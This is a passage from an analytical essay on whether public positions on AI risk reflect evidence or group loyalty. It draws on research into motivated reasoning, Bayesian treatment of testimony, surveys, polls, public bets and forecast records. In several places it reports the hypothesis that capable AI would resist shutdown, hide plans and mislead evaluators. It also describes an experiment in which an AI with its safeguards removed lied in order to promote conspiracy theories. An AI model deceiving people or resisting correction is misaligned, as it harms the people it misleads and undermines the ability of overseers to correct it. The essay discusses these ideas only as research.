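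People follow bad arguments too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 1,092 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. The researchers had removed the AI's safeguards and allowed it to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Another group talked to an ordinary version told to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it worked about as well as before. This is roughly what Levy would expect, because people responded to the evidence in front of them and believed false things when that evidence was bad.

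### Identity and skill with numbers

Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition holds that people judge evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group. This leads to the more pessimistic prediction that people who reason well will be more biased than others, because they are better at explaining away unwelcome evidence. Kahan and three colleagues reported this result in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017).

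In one experiment, people saw a small table of results that is easy to misread. For example, 25 people who use a skin cream might get better and 7 get worse, while 32 people who don't use it get better and 18 get worse. More people got better without the cream, but 78% of those who used it improved, compared with 64% of the others. People who were good with numbers read the table more accurately than others when it was about skin cream. When the same figures were supposed to show the effect of a gun-control law on crime, Democrats and Republicans tended to read them in their own side's favour, and the people who were best with numbers were the most divided.

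Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate this last result. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent team that had replicated it, six that had failed to, and three that had got mixed results. Kahan and a co-author replied that the failures might come from small and unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro's team therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, and first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They asked about gun control and four other divisive subjects.

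People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But being good with numbers helped people by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned the other way, with people of below-average numerical skill doing 19 points better when the answer suited them and those of above-average skill doing only 2 points better.

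So the evidence weighs against Kahan's claim that skilled reasoners are more biased, but it still indicates that the bias is real. The bias remained at about 8 points when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about the subject, which makes it harder to explain as a reasonable use of prior knowledge. Some of it could still be expressive responding, since people can also pick the wrong answer to a puzzle out of loyalty.

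The bias also depends on how hard the puzzle is. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) used a table about whether Muslim prayer rooms increase support for extremism. Explaining how to do the sums reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Perhaps people had fallen back on their existing opinions because the sums were tedious. Or perhaps they wanted a particular answer and could no longer persuade themselves of it once the right one was obvious.

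In surveys, the best-informed Americans are still very divided about climate change, and the failed replications do not explain why. *Pro-Science Beliefs* cites similar findings for stem cell research, the big bang and evolution, where Democrats and Republicans who reflect more disagree more. Levy thinks people who know more about science and politics also know better which sources their own side trusts. If so, skill at reasoning can leave people further from their opponents' views without making them more biased.

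### What a motive shows about a claim

Even if researchers showed that someone holds a belief for social reward, the belief could still be true. Judging whether a claim is true by where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The teacher may have come to think that executives are overpaid because she wanted to please her colleagues, but her motive doesn't affect whether they are overpaid.

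Traldi's *Political Beliefs* describes a more careful kind of argument, the "debunking argument", which concludes only that a person should give up or at least doubt a belief that has a certain kind of cause. If the teacher realises that she would have thought executives were overpaid whatever they did for their companies, she has lost her reason for thinking so. She might still look at the evidence and find that her colleagues were right.

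A motive also affects how much other people can learn from what someone says. Suppose that a listener thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and then hears a friend assert it. The friend would very probably assert it if it were true, with probability 0.9. But her group likes to hear it, so she would assert it with probability 0.8 even if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new probability should be

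(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81, or about 11%.

If the friend would assert the claim with probability only 0.2 when it was false, the result would be

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27, or about 33%.

In the first case the friend's word is almost no evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it either. It would be evidence against the claim only if she were more likely to assert it when it was false than when it was true. That might happen in a group that tests loyalty with absurd claims, as Williams describes.

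The likelihoods matter more than the speaker's motive. An engineer's wish for her colleagues' respect may lead her to warn that a bridge is unsafe. If they respect only engineers whose calculations are right, that wish makes her warning more reliable. A person with no social motive can still be a poor informant. Someone who repeats whatever a bad newspaper prints may also assert false claims with probability 0.8.

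It also matters whether people offer an argument or only their word. If the friend produces measurements, the listener can check them, and her wish for approval does not change the figures. But it may have affected which measurements she showed, so the listener should ask what she left out.

Evidence from many unreliable people can add up if they make up their minds independently. If ten such people each have a 0.9 probability of asserting a claim if it is true and 0.8 if it is false, and all ten assert it, the probability that it is true rises from 10% to about 26%. People who all want the approval of the same group, or who all trust the same newspaper, do not make up their minds independently. If nine of the ten repeat what the first one says, all ten provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is only about 11%. On both Levy's explanation and Simler's, therefore, the size of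 a group is little evidence of whether it is right.

A denial from the friend in the first case would be more informative than her assertion. She would deny the claim with probability 0.1 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so her denial would lower the listener's probability from 10% to about 5%. So it makes sense to pay particular attention when people say something their own group doesn't want to hear.

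### Turning the charge around

Anyone who accuses others of believing things for approval is open to the same accusation. Sceptics about a popular view can also gain approval from their friends, and some groups admire people who see through others' motives. Levy suggests, for example, that people who claim we live in a "post-truth" age, in which others no longer care about facts, may accept that claim because it flatters them.

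If both sides are equally unreliable, their assertions cancel out. Suppose the friend in the first case asserts the claim and an opponent denies it. The opponent belongs to a group that likes denials, and would deny the claim with probability 0.9 if it were false and 0.8 if it were true. The friend's assertion multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 and the opponent's denial multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, so the listener is back at 10% and has to look at the evidence. The same is true whether the argument is about AI risk or executive pay. But two sides can both have friends to please without being equally unreliable.

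Outsiders cannot know why a person adopted a belief, as Simler admits, but a listener can sometimes judge how reliable people are without knowing their motives. Suppose a man has predicted a flood in each of the last ten springs, and nine of them were dry. He would probably predict one this year whether or not it was coming, so his neighbours can discount his forecast without knowing whether he enjoys the attention or trusts a bad almanac.

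## Doomers, accelerationists and AI ethicists as groups

People who argue about AI in public often sort one another into three camps. Doomers expect extinction or a comparable catastrophe, accelerationists want faster progress and few restraints, and AI ethicists put present harms such as bias and surveillance first. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen calls such camps tribes because their members share assumptions about AI, feel some camaraderie, and have their own events, funders and online spaces. Justen works at a journalism centre and discloses that it gets money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the work on catastrophic risk.

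### What each camp claims

People whom others call doomers usually describe their field as AI safety. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, gives a version of their case in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power, that this may happen soon, and that such a machine could pursue goals at odds with human welfare unless its makers take great care. He relies partly on a thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI will achieve more of its final goal, whatever that is, by staying switched on, gathering resources and hiding any plans that people would stop. If this is right, more capable systems should resist shutdown and mislead their evaluators more often, until someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

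Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began on Twitter in late 2022. Its founding text, which Justen quotes, urges people to follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter civilisations that turn more free energy into utility. This idea seems compatible with any observation. Other accelerationist claims are easier to test. Investors such as Marc Andreessen worry that established companies will use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals, and that delays will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. If they are right, strict regulation should lead to fewer new AI companies and slower medical progress.

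The best-known phrase in AI ethics, "stochastic parrots," comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They applied it to large language models because, in their view, these models string likely words together without understanding them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that AI ethicists trace AI's failures to social systems that encode and spread historical inequities. If this view is right, AI will go on making more mistakes about people who already face discrimination, and technical fixes will not be enough unless those people have a say in how it is built. Justen dates much of the field's energy to 2016 research that found racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing.

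Each camp makes some claims that could turn out to be false, and a person could accept any of them because of the evidence.

Many people reject the labels or fit them badly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treats "doomer" and "accelerationist" as name-calling. Häggström has tried to work in both ethics and safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian views, and compare AI to electricity or the internet. Justen doesn't count people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view as a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or spends millions to promote it. People within a camp also disagree. Some in AI safety think the company Anthropic is hypocritical for building a technology it warns about, while others hope that a cautious company at the frontier will make AI safer.

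### Group markers and rewards

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field gives the examples of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. These are forecasts, but listeners also infer from them which camp a person belongs to. If someone moves from 10% to 12%, their forecast has changed, but most listeners will still place them in the same camp.

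"e/acc" is closer to a pure group marker. Adding it to a profile name takes seconds and doesn't commit the person to any particular forecast. Justen reports that fewer people use the label than at its peak in 2024, although much of the movement's opposition to regulation has passed to the "Tech Right" around Donald Trump. People can evidently drop a marker and keep the beliefs that went with it. "Stochastic parrots", by contrast, is a claim about how language models work. Someone may repeat it because they find it convincing, because it shows which researchers they admire, or both.

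Each camp can also reward and penalise its members. The table draws mainly on Justen's account.

| | Status | Funding and jobs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Readers and upvotes on LessWrong; support from prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton | More than $530 million from Coefficient Giving since 2016; jobs at safety organisations and AI companies | Ridicule for believing science fiction; attacks from the Trump administration and from rival doomers |
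| Accelerationists | Followers on X; approval from well-known investors | Venture capital; posts and influence in the Trump administration | Hostility from Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies; accusations of greed |
| AI ethicists | Recognition at specialist conferences and among left-leaning critics of AI | University posts; research institutes; jobs on ethics teams at technology companies | Attacks from the Trump administration; conflict with employers, as when Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 |

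These rewards may not have caused anyone's beliefs. An organisation that works on extinction risk will mostly hire people who already worry about it. Financial incentives can also conflict. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's funds, was a major early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he moved a stake now worth more than $500 million into a separate nonprofit vehicle.

Most people in all three camps have little personal stake in whether their beliefs about AI are right. If AI kills everyone, a person who expected it will be no better off than one who did not. An investor who overestimates how useful AI will be can lose a fortune, but gains little from being right about extinction. Researchers who study biased facial recognition are usually not the people police arrest by mistake. Engineers who have to keep a particular system under control have more at stake, because they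 may find out within days that they were wrong.

Some members of these groups have changed their minds in ways their friends at the time would not have liked. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians, a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, and wanted machines to surpass human intelligence as fast as possible. He later became one of the best-known people calling for AI development to stop. A desire for the Extropians' approval does not explain this change well. His warnings did gain him a large audience, but mostly years after he began to worry.

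Häggström describes clearer social pressure within his own camp. He writes that until about 2022, people in AI safety treated talk of slowing down AI as almost taboo because they feared looking like Luddites. His testimony is about what people were willing to say, and it does not show that they came to believe what they said. It also suggests that fear of disapproval once made doomers sound less alarmed than they were.

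### Accusations about motives

Some AI ethicists accuse doomers of raising the alarm about extinction to distract people from harms that AI companies are causing now. Häggström cites a 2023 article in *The Atlantic* titled "AI doomerism is a decoy", in which the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker dismissed existential risk as a ghost story. The accusation combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects, and only the second is easy to test. Häggström reports two early attempts. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after two open letters publicized extinction risk in spring 2023, and found that they rose substantially over the rest of the year. Other events that year, such as the release of GPT-4, may have caused the rise instead. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first heard about AI safety concerns were more willing to support action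 on the ethicists' concerns. Both results are evidence against the idea that concern about extinction reduces concern about current harms, though neither shows what anyone intended.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that doomers and accelerationists both come from a group of seven movements they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good) and longtermism. Torres expects doomers to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it. The history partly supports this argument. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon gave them their first major funding. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all signed a statement about the risk of extinction while racing to build more powerful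 systems.

Häggström concedes much of this but objects to what he calls "grievance archaeology", in which Gebru and Torres search the movements' past for links to eugenics and racism. He also complains that they quoted Hinton's view that superintelligence is a more serious threat than bias, but left out the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that people urgently need to confront bias too. Torres may be right about what doomers will do later. That would be a reason to be careful about alliances with them, but it wouldn't affect whether an AI could escape human control.

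Doomers question the ethicists' motives as well. Häggström thinks AI ethicists rarely explain why they reject the arguments for existential risk, and he looks for psychological reasons. One is that speakers began by joking about the *Terminator* films to seem level-headed, and came to believe their own dismissals by repeating them. Another is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. An ethicist could reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts an unprecedented catastrophe, and that she has more important work than refuting each version of that prediction. Häggström is also judging his opponents' arguments, which people on any side of a dispute tend to do badly.

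He finds the hostility between these two camps lopsided. He had expected each to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from ethicists. His conversations are mostly with people in AI safety, who might be less candid in public.

Accelerationists say that companies such as Anthropic use talk of safety to obtain rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. This would be a sensible strategy for a large company, but it is a less plausible motive for a professor with no company or for the doomers who want Anthropic itself to stop. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues more carefully that companies can exploit stories about powerful and uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the stories are true.

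Critics accuse accelerationists of greed in turn. When Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, his former strategist Steve Bannon complained that "tech bros" were enriching themselves. Many accelerationists have money in AI, but some may have invested because they already believed in it. The strength of their argument that delay could lead to deaths depends on how many lives AI is likely to save.

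Opponents of regulation also accuse critics of AI of having political motives. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump called the campaign against AI and its data centres a hoax by the "Radical Left". Stan replied with a poll of 1,503 likely voters by *The New York Times* and Siena College, in which 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centres for AI. The poll shows that opposition is not confined to the left, but it is a weak reply to the charge about motives because the gap between the parties is large.

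### Hanson on partiality towards humans

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson describes a series of recorded conversations about AI risk with people on many sides, including Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Katja Grace. He concluded that the best single explanation for their differences is how far each person favours humans over AIs, much as some people favour their own nation or race over others.

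According to Hanson, the more strongly people favour humans over AIs, the more they expect AIs to have strange values and to be selfish, deceptive and good at organising a revolt. They also expect humans to change more slowly and to keep some essential core. Hanson thinks AIs will be descendants of humanity who inherit many of its habits, and that law and competition keep the peace better than affection does. He argues that human descendants would also change, gain power and perhaps rebel, and asks why people should fear AI descendants more. He traces the preference for humans to an instinct to side with one's own faction, which people over-apply to AI because it seems so different. He says being on the autistic spectrum may make him more tolerant of unusual minds, but sees no reason to think this makes him wrong.

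Hanson's explanation is social in a different way from Simler's. Someone could side with humans against AIs without gaining anyone's approval, so the explanation doesn't by itself make fear of AI a crony belief. Hanson also allows that causation runs both ways, since people who have other reasons to think AIs will be dangerous may favour humans as a result. Separately, he opposes strong regulation now because he thinks an imminent catastrophe would require too many unlikely coincidences, and that argument doesn't depend on how anyone feels about AIs.

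Hanson's evidence is that the opinions are correlated. He writes that this would be "puzzling and hard to explain" unless partiality were an important social force. A reader suggested another explanation, that many doomers may think of AI as something like "grey goo", imaginary machines that mindlessly copy themselves, and so doubt that it will have values at all. On this view, people who disagree about whether AI will have values will naturally disagree about many other questions, including whether it would be sad for machines to replace humans.

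### Opinions that go together

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. Most were academics and some worked in industry. About a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship on AI risk that also funded the study. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two sets, and calls them "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a badly behaved AI. They also tended to want advanced AI sooner. Others tended to expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

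These are clusters of beliefs, and Field did not show that people fall into two separate groups. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in agreement. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought humans could always just turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others, though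 the first group had only about 25 people.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. People who worry about AI may also seek out the research, or join a community where they pick up both the worry and the vocabulary. Safety researchers know these terms from their jobs, and they were much less likely than others to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on the five-point scale against 3.27 for academics. Even a small number of them could account for part of the correlation. A term such as "coherent extrapolated volition", which only 8% knew well or fairly well, could also mark group membership, since few people outside the community would have reason to use it.

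Participants also read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, but their opinions barely changed. Field takes this as a sign of firmly held worldviews. However, 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

### Why a shared premise can look like a camp

Opinions can go together even if nobody rewards anyone for them. Suppose that half of a group of researchers think advanced AI will have goals of its own. Among these, 80% think it would resist being switched off and 80% think it could cause a catastrophe. Among the rest, 20% think each of these things. Suppose also that, apart from this premise, a researcher's two opinions have nothing to do with each other. The share who hold both is then

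0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34

If the opinions were unrelated in the whole group, the share would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.09 by each opinion's variance of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.36. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, so a single disagreement about what AI will be like has made these opinions count as linked and the group look like two camps.

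Social reward could also produce the correlation of 0.36, if colleagues approved of people who expressed both opinions. So could trust in the same sources, or like-minded people seeking one another's company. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. For the same reason, Hanson's correlations cannot establish that partiality is involved.

Field found that whether people thought some AIs might deserve moral concern for their own sake had little correlation with their other beliefs, although safety researchers agreed with it more than others did. This fits badly with the idea that people adopt a camp's opinions wholesale. Perhaps people's answers depend less directly on whether they think AI is controllable, or perhaps neither side had yet made the answer a test of membership.

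### What guests on a podcast disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give for their views on AI. They used several AI models to extract guests' conclusions about AI's risks and effects from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. They broke down the argument for each of the 1,943 conclusions into premises about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. Two people checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

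The researchers compared different speakers' optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and looked for the premises on which each pair first disagreed. About 40% of these disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that a failure would leave no second chance.

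Arguments about jobs were also mostly about causes and forecasts. Arguments about AI companions were more often about values, such as whether a machine's company is as good as a human's. There were too few arguments about companions to be sure of this difference.

This is evidence that the camps differ in more than values or attitudes. Their members make incompatible claims about how AI will behave, so at least the content of their beliefs meets the anticipated-experience criterion. But Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and note that people's stated reasoning can differ from what convinced them in private. On Williams's account, people need plausible reasons for a belief even if they adopted it to please others, so a crony belief could come with good causal premises. Guests on a long technical podcast may also talk more about mechanisms, and less about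 loyalty, than the same people do on social media.

### Whether ethics and safety are really separate

Bristow and colleagues argue that the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety is in many ways a false binary. The conflict drew wide attention in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Some AI ethicists criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues say that the two communities overlap, that there is widespread goodwill between them, and that opinions about AI are too varied to fit on two sides. They think stereotypes of the two communities persist partly because people are afraid to speak up when they think they alone disagree with their community. If so, each camp may look more united than it is. They recommend that people publicly acknowledge when they agree with the other side.

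Roytburg and Miller found a sharper division in co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp, safety or ethics, compared with about 50% if they had chosen partners at random.

The 83.1% makes the two fields look more separate than they are, because 51% of these authors had used both safety and ethics keywords. Only 27% had used just safety keywords, and 22% just ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety author were with another safety author, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author were with another ethics author. These figures fit the overall 83.1% exactly if every collaboration counted was within safety, within ethics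 or between the two. So Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

They also measured how often a chain of co-authors connects a safety author to an ethics author. Within five steps, 16.9% of such pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random, so the gap is real but fairly small. They stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration reflects how scientific collaboration works in general.

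Researchers choose co-authors who know the same methods, work in the same department and attend the same conferences. Cardiologists rarely write papers with dermatologists, for example, but that isn't evidence that either group holds its beliefs to please colleagues. Separate networks could still make social reward stronger, because a person whose collaborators all belong to one camp has more to lose by disagreeing with it.

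### The general public

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree about the risks of AI, whereas we would expect them to disagree if their opinions showed political loyalty. The Pew Research Center found Republicans more worried than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, and the two equally worried in 2025. A YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, which Hanson quotes, found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, with no meaningful difference between the parties. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the parties nearly agreed on regulation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow down development.

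People divide more by party over companies, individuals and building projects. The Axios Harris poll found that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of OpenAI's reputation grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that Americans overall viewed Elon Musk unfavourably by a net 20 points, while Republicans viewed him favourably by a net 31. These opinions may depend more on whom people see as allies than on how dangerous they think AI is.

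An opinion works poorly as a group marker if people don't know which group holds it, and many Americans seem unsure which party stands for what on AI. In the Navigator survey, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were undecided, compared with 20% on immigration. Democrats led by nine points overall, but *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in the *New York Times*/Siena poll a few weeks earlier. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which few people thought either party had an advantage. In total, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, a concern that crossed party lines.

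When Trump dismissed the dangers of AI as a hoax in September 2026, many Republicans did not follow his lead. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation in AI. While 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job overall, only 40% approved of how he was handling AI policy. Most of the rest were unsure.

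Republicans did warm to AI itself over the next few weeks. In Navigator's September survey, 47% of them viewed it favourably and 48% unfavourably. By 1–5 October, those figures were 54% and 39%, a net gain of 16 points. Some Republicans may have been following Trump, who had met technology leaders and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. But they had favoured AI by 17 points in December 2025, almost the same margin as in October, so they may just have returned to their usual opinion after a month of alarming news. Net favourability also rose by 22 points among men aged 55 and over and by 10 among Americans as a whole.

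People can like AI and still want it to be safe, so the rise in favourability does not show that Republicans stopped worrying about the risks. A better test would ask the same people the same question about risk before and after Trump changed his position. He softened his tone in November, but these polls had ended by early October.

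## Testing whether an AI position is a group marker

Two doomers can say the same things about AI even though one wants to please friends and the other has studied the evidence. A third might have taken the view from a trusted expert without caring whether others approve. To tell them apart, an observer needs a situation in which they would behave differently. The same applies to accelerationists and AI ethicists.

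### Betting on the end of the world

Simler counts reluctance to bet as a symptom of a crony belief. People can win approval just by stating a belief, and betting on it would add the risk of losing money. People who mean what they say should accept a bet that looks good at the probability they state, whether they relied on evidence or on someone they trust.

Doomers can't collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, even if they are right. *Betting on bad futures* describes a way around this that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The doomer gets the money first and pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

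Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Yudkowsky. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless an AI outside human control has ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

Let p be the probability that someone gives to doom before the repayment date. They keep the $100 either way, and repay R only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − p. Ignoring interest, they break even when

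R = 100 / (1 − p)

Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% should therefore be willing to repay up to $200, and someone who puts it at 10% up to $111.

Ordinary interest over the 13 years of the bet far exceeds that extra $11. $100 grows to $129 at 2% a year above inflation, and to about $200 at 5.5%. Spread over the same period, a 10% chance of doom is equivalent to only about 0.8 percentage points of annual interest, and people's borrowing rates differ by far more than that. Someone who put the chance of doom at 10% would be sensible to turn down Caplan's terms, so we can learn very little from refusals by people who give moderate probabilities.

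Accepting a bet is also ambiguous evidence of belief. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan says he sees it primarily as a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. By the same arithmetic, someone taking Yudkowsky's side who would otherwise borrow at 2% should accept if they put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35%, and someone who would otherwise borrow at more than 5.5% should accept even if they don't fear doom at all. Yudkowsky also had another reason, perhaps a half-joking one. According to the terms, he was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record in public bets to keep the world from ending.

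Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that a second doomer, Greg Colburn, has accepted $250 in return for $500 at the start of 2030. This is better evidence of sincerity, because Colburn is in effect borrowing for under four years at a real interest rate of more than 19% a year. If he could otherwise borrow at 5% above inflation, he would need to put the probability of doom by 2030 at roughly 39% or more to break even. But because the bet is public, someone might also accept poor terms to publicize the danger or show commitment to the belief.

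Caplan adds that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him, and that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years. He thinks doomers obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is 99% sure the world will end before 2030, since that person should be willing to repay up to $10,000 for $100 now. It is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 20%, and so would most likely have to repay the debt, or someone who expects the catastrophe in 2040.

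### Bets that both sides can collect

People can avoid most of these problems by betting on something that would happen while everyone is still alive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted American GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The usual growth rate is about 2%. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against a 15% rise in that period.

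At these odds, MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side does if it is below. The stakes are large enough to hurt, so both sides probably mean what they say. But MacAskill's side would win in a world where most people had suddenly become richer and an extra dollar mattered less, so people who think the chance is 25% might reasonably decline the bet.

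The bet also cannot separate doomers from accelerationists, because both expect AI to change the economy dramatically. MacAskill evidently expects fast growth and worries about it, since his $40,000 will go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks if he wins. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a similar bet that pays out whether the change is good or bad. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, can win $5,000 if Caplan judges that something sufficiently dramatic has happened by the end of 2044. Caplan writes that Karnofsky suspects AI will transform the world economy but is undecided about the direction.

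The terms of a bet can be so wide that people who disagree about AI would take the same side. zeshen, a LessWrong user, repeats the conditions of a wager by an AI sceptic called Freddie. Freddie wins only if several conditions hold in February 2029. For example, American unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its 2026 level. Someone could expect AI to put one worker in ten out of a job and still back Freddie. zeshen backs him on nearly every condition, but not on the one that no occupational category loses half its jobs, because some categories are very small.

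A bet can also force a concession. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would take longer to reach certain milestones than others expected. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes one of them admitting that "my AI timelines were simply too long" and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. His error was hard to deny because the bettors had agreed in advance what would count.

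None of these bets has a prominent AI ethicist on either side, although many of the ethicists' claims would be easy to bet on. For example, an ethicist and an accelerationist could bet on whether next year's facial recognition systems will make more mistakes about black women than about white men.

### Forecast records

If a group rewards its members for exaggerating, their forecasts should err in the direction the group favours. Doomers and accelerationists would overestimate AI progress, and critics who call AI overhyped would underestimate it. Members who trust bad sources would make the same errors, so a record of such errors can show that a group is biased but not why.

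Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

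AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted this, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

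*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that warns of catastrophe, predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70–90% as fast. So the scenario and the company leaders erred in the direction we would expect from their camps, but their errors were much smaller than those of people who expected slow progress. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and did not sort the forecasters by camp, so his comparison is only a rough guide to how accurate doomers, accelerationists and ethicists have been.

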